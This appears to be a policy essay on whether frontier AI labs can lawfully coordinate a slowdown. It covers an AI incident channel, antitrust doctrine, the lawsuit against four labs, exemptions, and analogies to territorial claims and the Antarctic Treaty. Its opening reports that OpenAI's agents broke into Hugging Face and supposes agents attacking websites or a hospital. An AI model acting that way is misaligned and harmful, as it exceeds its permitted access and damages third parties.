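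The incident channel also lacks basic details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests the channel might cover an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

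The closest Cold War precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel would not limit training, just as the 1971 agreement did not limit weapons. But the channel could stop one government from mistaking a lab's accident for an attack, and it would give officials practice at exchanging facts that neither side likes to admit.

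Triolo points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give American labs 72 hours to report them, including incidents involving models they use only internally. California already requires labs to report serious incidents to the state but usually allows 15 days, which would be too slow to warn another government about an attack in progress.

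## May competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

The United States and the Soviet Union needed nobody's permission to limit their missiles in 1972, because no higher authority can forbid states to make a treaty. For the same reason, nobody can reliably make them keep one. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself.

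American labs are subject to a government that can forbid them to make an agreement to slow down, or order every lab in the country to do what the agreement would have required. In early December 2026, such an agreement might have violated antitrust law, and no statute required the labs to slow down.

### How companies can agree without signing anything

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show that rivals agreed on something, so a lab that decides by itself to slow down does not violate Section 1, even if its competitors later make the same decision for their own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must allege facts that point to an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough.

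The agreement doesn't have to be written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved they had discussed it with one another, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew the plan depended on the others joining.

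Labs that copied Bush and Gorbachev's matching announcements of arms cuts in 1991 could face a legal challenge. If two companies announced matching cuts in production, a plaintiff could argue that they had made an agreement, with the first announcement as the offer and the second as the acceptance.

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, shows how easily a unilateral promise can become an agreement. It commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to AGI first. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help. The two companies would then have an agreement that one of them would stop making a product.

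### When courts refuse to hear excuses

Courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide markets as illegal per se, which means that they condemn them without considering whether they did any good. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where a court weighs how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, describes it as an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, which a court could condemn per se. Courts sometimes make exceptions, as in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless rivals agree on some rules, though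 it still struck down the league's restrictions on television broadcasts. Labs already sell AI models without agreeing on how fast to improve them, so they would have to argue that some future, safe kind of AI could never reach the market without such an agreement.

If the labs won that argument, a court would judge their agreement under the rule of reason, where another precedent would count against them. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that cut-price engineering endangers the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and an industry could not decide otherwise for itself. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a carefully monitored pause, because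 the people at risk from AI are mostly not its customers, though labs could hardly count on that.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine allows competitors to agree to restrictions that are reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. For example, two labs that jointly built a safety testing centre might agree not to release a model until the centre had finished testing it.

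A bare pause is hard to defend legally because the restriction serves no joint project. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have emphasized developing safety protocols together and treated delayed releases as a consequence. Judges look at what companies do as well as how they describe it, but his advice suggests that the same delay could be lawful or unlawful depending on what the labs agreed to do during it.

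### Tests, standards, pauses and borders

Labs that share safety tests still decide separately what to build and when to sell it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Two labs that told each other when their next models were due would be sharing the kind of information that helps competitors avoid competing.

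A shared safety standard is usually lawful too, if newcomers can meet it and members may exceed it. European carmakers broke the second condition when they cooperated on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes and agreed not to clean them any better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An AI safety standard would raise the same legal problem if labs agreed not to exceed it so that none of them looked less careful than the others.

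Whether a pause is lawful depends largely on how the labs commit to it. Felstead considers four designs that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. All four start with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. In the first design, each lab chooses whether to pause, under public pressure. In the second, the labs sign a contract with one another. In the third, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, including one at another lab. In the fourth, a law requires the pause.

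The auditor design is the hardest to judge. It gets some support from *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025 by the federal appeals court that covers California. Customers had sued several hotels that bought the same pricing software. According to Steptoe's *antitrust and ai agreements beyond price fixing*, the customers lost because the software relied largely on public data and the hotels didn't have to follow its advice. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic can probably both use METR as an evaluator if each decides for itself how to respond to METR's findings. A promise by each company to stop whenever METR finds a fault at the other would be quite different, because one lab's failure would reduce the other's output.

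| Arrangement | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab decides alone to slow down** | Lawful | There is no agreement |
| **Labs test each other's models** | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Each still sets its own pace |
| **Labs adopt a minimum safety standard** | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Members can exceed it and newcomers can meet it |
| **Labs promise a shared auditor to pause** | Uncertain | One lab's failure stops another lab's work |
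| **Labs promise each other to pause** | High risk of per se illegality | Competitors agree to produce less |
| **Labs divide customers or countries** | Illegal per se | Competitors agree not to compete |

States draw borders by treaty all the time. If OpenAI took consumers and Anthropic took businesses under an agreement, executives could go to prison.

The kind of pause that would work best also carries the most legal risk. Rivals can trust a pause more if it includes a firm commitment, a duty to report failures, inspections and a penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that these features would also prove in court that an agreement existed and show its terms. A cautious antitrust lawyer would therefore tell a lab to avoid the explicit, checkable commitments that arms control negotiators try to secure.

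### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent individual subscribers across the United States who have paid for these services since 12 September.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal. Musk shared it about an hour later with the words "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support that day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for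 an antitrust exemption. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get slower improvements and so less for their money. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't dispute the danger, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private companies control its safety. Arab48's report on the lawsuit (2026) adds that the plaintiffs want the court to ban joint limits on the speed of development, computing power and release dates, while leaving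 each company free to slow down by itself.

The case looks weak on the first legal question. Musk didn't commit to anything by saying "Dario is right", and in the public statements no one said how much anyone would slow down or when. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the talks Lehane described seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow down. Anthropic also released a new model four days after the plaintiffs sued, whereas the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* changed their behaviour after getting the letter.

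Later events may help the plaintiffs, who could try to add the announcements that Anthropic and OpenAI made within hours of each other on 30 November. OpenAI's invitation to other developers to match its promise may be especially useful to them. But each company described its decision as its own.

Even if the companies were unlikely to lose an antitrust suit, a loss could be expensive, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their damages. In a hypothetical case where a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 30 million Americans, the harm after a year would be $360 million and the award $1.08 billion. A single defendant could have to pay the full award, whatever its share of sales.

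The case was still before the San Francisco judge on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), and no ruling on the alleged agreement had been reported.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between labs, or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He was asking for permission to talk, although his plan also included common limits on the rate of progress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

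Many antitrust specialists think the labs don't need a waiver to cooperate on safety, including Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Joe Biden. Kanter says the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees that labs may test models together and share information about threats. Miller, one of the firm's lawyers, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

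This mostly answers a different question from the one Felstead raises. Vinson & Elkins also calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation, because a pact between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. Lawyers on both sides could accept that joint testing is fairly safe legally and that a joint pause is very risky. They disagree more about how much legal uncertainty deters the safer kind of cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to remove that deterrent.

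The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about a joint slowdown and reported their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' case.

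A lab can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who leads the antitrust division, has said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". But a business review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit.

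The agencies' 2000 guidelines included safety zones for collaborations that posed little threat to competition. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF regrets that the Biden administration withdrew them. The think tank ICLE wants the agencies to restore the general safety zone, which covered competitors with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent. That would help two small companies more than the leading labs, whose combined share is surely much larger. The safety zone also did not cover agreements that are illegal per se.

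Congress has come closer to acting on information sharing. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on an effort to pass an exemption as part of the annual defence bill, and Bloomberg's source said the bill already included the senators' proposal. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill's contents on 1 December, so no exemption was yet in force. If the senators' exemption passes, it will protect warnings between labs but not an agreement to pause.

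Companies could also coordinate under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies for national defence and gives those that follow it a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. For a pause in AI development, the attorney general would have to find that no approach less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. It's far from certain that a pause would qualify, and the government would have to support it.

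The current administration has shown little sign of that. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion when he first criticised the idea, and that he didn't name Anthropic. Some critics on the left also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for one "a ruse".

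### A law that binds every lab

A statute imposing a pause would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic could lobby Congress for the statute together, although they would risk a lawsuit by agreeing to a pause between themselves. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law generally doesn't punish competitors for jointly lobbying the government, even if the law they want would reduce competition.

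A statute could also remove a lab's fear of being the only one to stop. In the first of the earlier payoff tables, a lab gained at most 4 by racing. If a law made the expected fine for racing more than 4, each lab would do better by holding back, whatever it thought the other would do, so the labs would not need to trust each other. The size of the fine would depend on enforcement. If regulators caught only half of all breaches, it would have to be more than 8.

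Existing laws don't do this. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally doesn't cover testing before a model goes on the market, or models used only for internal research. It might therefore not cover an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

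Several American states have passed their own AI laws without waiting for Congress. Since the start of 2026, California has made large developers publish their plans for managing serious risks and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois will require independent compliance audits every year from 2028.

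None of these laws limits how fast a lab may advance, whether by capping the computing used in training or by imposing a waiting period between models. The EU comes closest, since the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but by then the company has already built it. The laws could still support a pause, because they require records and incident reports that an inspector would need.

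Their penalties would also need to grow. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every eleven minutes or so. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth. A fine of that size might persuade a lab to file its reports on time, but a lab that expected to win the whole market by racing would probably pay the fine rather than slow down.

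A national law also works only where the government can enforce it. Congress could bind OpenAI and Anthropic and shut a Chinese lab out of the American market, but it couldn't stop that lab from training models in China. If Congress required a pause, American companies would no longer fear losing ground to one another, but the government might still fear being the only one to impose a pause. Removing that fear would take a treaty between states, which no higher authority could enforce.

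### Rules that come too late, or never

AI changes faster than legislation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect regulators to struggle to update rules based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute. They propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead, much as governments regulate banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. This would keep the right companies under supervision even as their methods change. It doesn't settle how fast those companies should be allowed to develop AI, and limiting their pace would require a way to measure it.

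Regulators may also end up serving the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules on pacing would burden new companies most and so create a cartel for Anthropic and other incumbents. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the labs sincerely believe what they say about safety, but adds that their companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

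A law can partly address the worry about newcomers by exempting small developers, as Anthropic's draft bill would, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A limit that applied only to the largest labs would give smaller ones a chance to catch up. The draft's high bar for blocking a model suggests that it is harder to keep incumbents from writing weak rules for themselves. But that risk is a weak reason to leave the matter to the companies, since a private agreement would give them even more control over the rules.

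A government may also decline to act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "HOAX". Eleven days after the *Buist* plaintiffs sued four of the leading labs, he brought the labs' heads together to sign the White House Accord, but the Accord gives the companies no antitrust immunity.

Congress may be more willing after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. That would be the first federal requirement aimed at the process the labs most fear, though an audit wouldn't slow it. The Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56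 in the Senate, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. Until Trump or enough Republicans support a binding limit, each lab can lawfully slow down only by deciding to on its own, with no assurance that the others will follow.

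## Is a lead in AI like territory that can be held?

People often say that a lab that slows down alone will lose ground, as if a lead in AI were land that one company occupies and another can take. International law has detailed rules about who holds land, and biologists and economists have studied why animals and people respect some claims and fight over others. None of this work was about AI, so anything it implies about the labs is an inference.

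A state can acquire land from another state by treaty, and until the twentieth century it could also do so by conquest. Land that belonged to no state, which lawyers call *terra nullius*, went to whichever state occupied it effectively, which meant governing it, for example by collecting taxes and settling disputes. Recognition by other states strengthened a claim, and their silence could count as consent. European governments often treated land as unowned even when people already lived there. Courts in several countries have since rejected that practice, including Australia's in 1992.

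### A Dutch flag on Palmas

In January 1906 the American general Leonard Wood landed on Palmas, an island less than three kilometres long between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and found a Dutch flag flying. The United States believed it had acquired the island from Spain in 1898 with the rest of the Philippines. The two governments asked a Swiss lawyer, Max Huber, to decide who owned it, and in April 1928 he ruled for the Netherlands.

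The American case rested largely on Spain's discovery of the island centuries earlier. Huber reasoned that Spain could not transfer rights it didn't have. Discovery gave Spain at most an incomplete title, which it had to complete by occupying the island within a reasonable time, and there was no good evidence that it ever did. The Dutch had made agreements with local rulers since 1677 and later collected taxes. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas (or Miangas)*, Huber gave discovery limited weight and relied on the "peaceful and continuous display of state authority".

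That display had to be recent as well as long. Huber, quoted in Roque (2025), says that a state whose title is disputed must show that its sovereignty "has continued to exist" up to the date that decides the case, which was 1898 for Palmas. The display also had to be public, so that a rival could object.

A state can win disputed territory despite having done little there, if its rival has done less. In 1933 an international court gave Denmark all of eastern Greenland, where it had hardly any presence, partly because Norway had no better claim. In 2002 Malaysia won two tiny islands from Indonesia, largely because the authorities there had regulated the collection of turtle eggs and set up a bird reserve.

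The AI industry has also rewarded use more than discovery. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but OpenAI made the first hugely popular product with it. Huber's ruling, however, let the Netherlands keep everyone else off Palmas, whereas OpenAI's success with the transformer gave it no right to stop Anthropic from using the same design.

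A patent is more like a title to land than a lead in AI is. In 1977 the law professor Edmund Kitch compared patents to mining claims in the American West, which let a prospector develop a site without others digging next to him. But a patent protects a method, and a rival may reach the same capability by another method. Google's competitors also kept building transformers after it obtained a US patent on them in 2019.

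### Why an intruder gives way

The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game to explain why animals often settle disputes over territory without a serious fight. Two animals want a patch worth 10. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the patch or losing 20 through injury, so each loses 5 on average. If only one fights, it gets the patch. If neither fights, they get 5 each on average.

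| | Animal B fights | Animal B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal A fights** | −5, −5 | 10, 0 |
| **Animal A gives way** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If the animals can't tell who was there first, the stable outcome is for each to fight half the time, which earns each 2.5 on average. They do better if the holder always fights and the intruder always gives way. The holder then gets 10 and the intruder gets 0, so an animal that is the holder half the time averages 5. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because an intruder that fights gets −5 instead of 0, and a holder that won't fight gets 5 instead of 10.

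The rule works only if both animals can tell which of them holds the territory. In the 1970s the zoologist Nick Davies studied male speckled wood butterflies, which hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The resident always won, usually within seconds. When Davies got two males to settle in the same patch, so that each behaved as the resident, their contests lasted about ten times as long. Later biologists have suggested other reasons why residents win, such as being warmer or more aggressive.

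The rule also depends on an injury doing more harm than the patch is worth. If the patch is worth 30 and an injured animal still loses 20, an intruder that fights expects to gain 5, so it no longer has a reason to give way.

A lab that challenges the leader risks much less than an animal does. It spends money on a new model, but a model that comes second can still earn a lot. The leader can cut its prices in response, but it can't injure the challenger or drive it off. If the labs believe that the winner may stay ahead for good, the prize is enormous. Maynard Smith's game predicts that challengers will not give way to the leader when the risk is this low or the prize is this large.

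Labs respect each other's ownership of buildings and chips because the law requires it. They therefore compete for these things before anyone owns them, and the economics of land claims is more useful for understanding that stage.

### How a rush can waste the prize

At noon on 22 April 1889, tens of thousands of people raced into part of what is now Oklahoma to claim free plots of land. Fresh Economic Thinking's *Is Antarctica the new Wild West of cowboy property claims?* (2024) calls the plots unclaimed, though the government had obtained the land from the Creek and Seminole nations. It also says the rush led to intense conflict despite the attempt at order. Settlers who sneaked in before noon became known as Sooners, and the courts spent years sorting out their claims.

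Under the rule of first possession, whoever takes an unowned thing first owns it. The rule is easy to apply, but people may spend heavily to be first. Suppose a plot is worth 100 and ten equally matched claimants each have a 10 per cent chance of getting it. Each expects to gain 10 on average, so each will spend up to 10 on faster horses or an earlier start. If all ten spend that much, they spend 100 in total. The winner comes out 90 ahead, the other nine lose 10 each, and the group gains nothing overall.

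The claimants might spend less in total than the prize is worth. In a standard economic model, each claimant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth 100, ten claimants spend 9 each, or 90 per cent of its value in total, while two spend 25 each, or half its value.

People can also waste resources by claiming land too early. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave 160 acres to settlers who lived on the land and farmed it for five years. The economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill argued in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) that the Act drew people onto land before it was worth farming. If a farm loses $10 a year until a railway arrives and is worth $100 afterwards, a settler can gain by moving in nearly ten years before the railway. With enough competition somebody will, and the early losses will use up almost all of the farm's value.

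Dean Lueck, another economist, showed in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995) that a rush wastes less when one claimant has a large advantage. In the two-claimant model, if one claimant gets four times as much speed for its money, the two spend a total of 32 instead of 50, because the weaker one has less reason to try. The leading AI labs are closely matched, so their competition should be nearly as wasteful as a rush between equals.

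### Where does a lead begin?

Unlike a surveyed border, a lead in AI is the distance between models that keep improving, and it depends on how it is measured. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into a single score. A later table from Epoch AI, which compiles the index, shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, 161.3 to 161.0, but the ranges of uncertainty around the two scores overlap almost completely.

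The same thing happened in September on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When GPT-6 Astra was released, it scored 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis then changed which tests it used. Four days later Fable scored 57 and Astra 55, and after another change three days later both scored 53. Anthropic's lead disappeared in a week, although neither lab had released anything new.

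Models with the same score can still differ greatly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40 per cent of the cost. Fable 5.1 did better at knowledge-based work and scientific computing, while Astra did better at automating workflows and some kinds of software work. A customer who cares mostly about price and one who cares mostly about science could reasonably disagree about which model was ahead.

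It can also be hard to tell who holds the lead. Published scores cover models that outsiders can test, but a lab may keep a stronger one for its own research, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months in 2026. Under Huber's test, a secret occupation of Palmas would not have supported a claim to the island. A secret model can still be very valuable to the lab that has it, but rivals can't give way to a lead they don't know about. If several labs each think they are ahead, they may all refuse to give way, like the two butterflies that both behaved as residents.

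### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest in that period, at 98 days. Epoch counts any improvement in the estimated score as a change of leader, and says that several of these leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant improvements.

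The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. For example, o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024, and both are OpenAI models, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch's scores suggest that OpenAI was also ahead from June 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Using Epoch's data, Globaia counts 12 changes between labs since March 2023, or one every three or four months on average.

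The lead kept changing in the autumn of 2026. After the tie in September, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index. In November Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place the same month (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Countries have held their positions much longer than companies have. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that American companies had developed every leading model since 2023, with Chinese models between 4 and 14 months behind. The gap remained in May 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

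These figures weaken the idea that one lab can hold the lead as a state holds land. They don't rule out a lab doing so later, because people still did most of the research behind these models. If AI systems take over that work and each model helps build the next, how often the lead changed in the past will be a poor guide to how long a lab can keep it.

### What a rival can copy and what it has to take

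When a state takes an island, the previous owner no longer has it. A lab, by contrast, can lose its advantage without losing anything it owns, because it can still use its training method after a rival learns it. Similarly, someone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, gets a working copy while the original owner keeps its own.

Chips, electricity and skilled researchers are like territory in that one lab's use of them limits another's. A chip can't run two labs' training jobs at full speed at once, and a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic stops working for Google.

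| What a lab has | Does it lose this if a rival gets it? | What keeps rivals out | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training methods** | No, only the advantage | Secrecy, some patents | Until a rival learns or rediscovers them |
| **Model weights** | No, only the advantage | Computer security | Until better models appear |
| **Chips** | Yes | Ownership or rental contracts | A few years |
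| **Sites and power** | Yes | Ownership, permits, supply contracts | Often decades |
| **Skilled staff** | Yes | Pay and loyalty | Until they leave |
| **Customers** | Partly, since many buy from several labs | Habit and the cost of switching | Varies a great deal |

Sites with a power supply are the most like territory, partly because they are land. They have boundaries and a registered owner, and a new grid connection can take years to get. A lab's hold on its staff is much less secure, because California, where several of the leading labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

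Copying helps explain why leads are short. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K2.6 for anyone to download in April 2026. In Epoch AI's table, it scores slightly above GPT-5, which took the lead in August 2025. Epoch estimates that since January 2026 the best freely downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. These figures don't show how much of the catching up comes from copying rather than independent research.

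The inputs that can't be copied probably help explain why the gap between countries has lasted longer. American labs have had easier access to the best chips, which Washington restricts for Chinese buyers, and to investors willing to pay for them. Among companies, a newcomer with enough money can buy these inputs. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 model matched the score of OpenAI's o3.

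### What the land rush explains about spending

If being at the top brought a lab an extra $100 million a week in sales, a seven-week lead would be worth $700 million, and a lab that spent $5 billion to get it would lose money unless it gained something else. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why labs probably don't spend so heavily just to lead the rankings for a few weeks. They may expect customers to stay after the lead ends, or hope that one lead will eventually be permanent. They may also want to secure chips, power and staff before their rivals do.

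The comparison with a land rush fits that last motive well. If only one company can have a particular site and power supply next year, a lab that waits to see whether it needs them may lose them. A lab may sign contracts before it has enough customers to pay for them, much as homesteaders moved onto land that could not yet support a farm. Several labs also pay to train models that do much the same things. Unlike homesteaders' haste, which mostly hurt their own families, haste in AI could harm people who never entered the race.

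Not all of the money is wasted, though. A lab whose model comes second has still built something people can use, whereas a claimant who reached an Oklahoma plot second got nothing. Competition also lowers prices, and the fall in price between Fable 5.1 and Astra benefited anyone who could use either. Measuring the waste would require comparing today's spending with what a slower industry would have spent to produce the same benefits, which nobody knows.

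The number of plots in Oklahoma was also fixed, while factories make more chips every year. If a lab owns 100,000 of the world's million best chips and the total doubles every year, its share falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent in two years unless it keeps buying. Buying early can still help when supplies are short, but it doesn't determine who will have the most chips later. Settlers had occupied most of the good land by nightfall on the day of the rush, whereas AI has no comparable point at which the claiming is over and labs can stop competing.

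Calling AI a frontier can also obscure the claims that authors already had to some of the material the labs used. The labs trained their models partly on other people's books and articles, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

How much a lab risks by pausing depends on what it has to give up. Anthropic's six-week training delay is nearly as long as a typical model's time at the top, so a lab could easily lose first place during a similar delay. On the record so far, it would have a fair chance of regaining the lead with a later model. Recovery would be much harder for a lab that sold its chips, gave up its power contracts or lost its best researchers during a pause. An agreement that stopped new training but let each lab keep those things would therefore require a smaller sacrifice than the talk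 of lost ground suggests, unless AI systems at a lab that didn't join start building their successors during the pause.

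## Could the labs' positions be frozen, divided or shared, as territory has been?

By the 1950s seven governments claimed parts of Antarctica. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. In December 1959 these nine governments and three others signed a treaty that left the question of ownership open. Other rivals have divided land between them or agreed that nobody may own it. Applying these settlements to AI labs again relies mostly on inference.

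### Freezing claims in Antarctica

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may still support research. Under Article IV, as printed in the UK Government's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), signing does not make a government give up its own claim or accept anyone else's, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force "shall constitute a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim".

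That last provision of Article IV removes the advantage a claimant would gain, under the rule applied to Palmas, by sending officials and settlers. Some claimants sent settlers anyway. IPS Journal reports that in 1978 Argentina moved a pregnant woman to its Esperanza Base, where she had the first baby born on the continent, and that Chile followed with births in 1984. Under Article IV, the births did not strengthen either country's claim.

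Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets governments with a vote send observers anywhere in Antarctica at any time. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the American think tank CSIS, counts 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024. New Zealand made the first, in 1963, at two stations run by its ally, the United States. In 2020 an American team gave about 36 hours' notice before visiting three stations, including one that China was still building, and found no violations.

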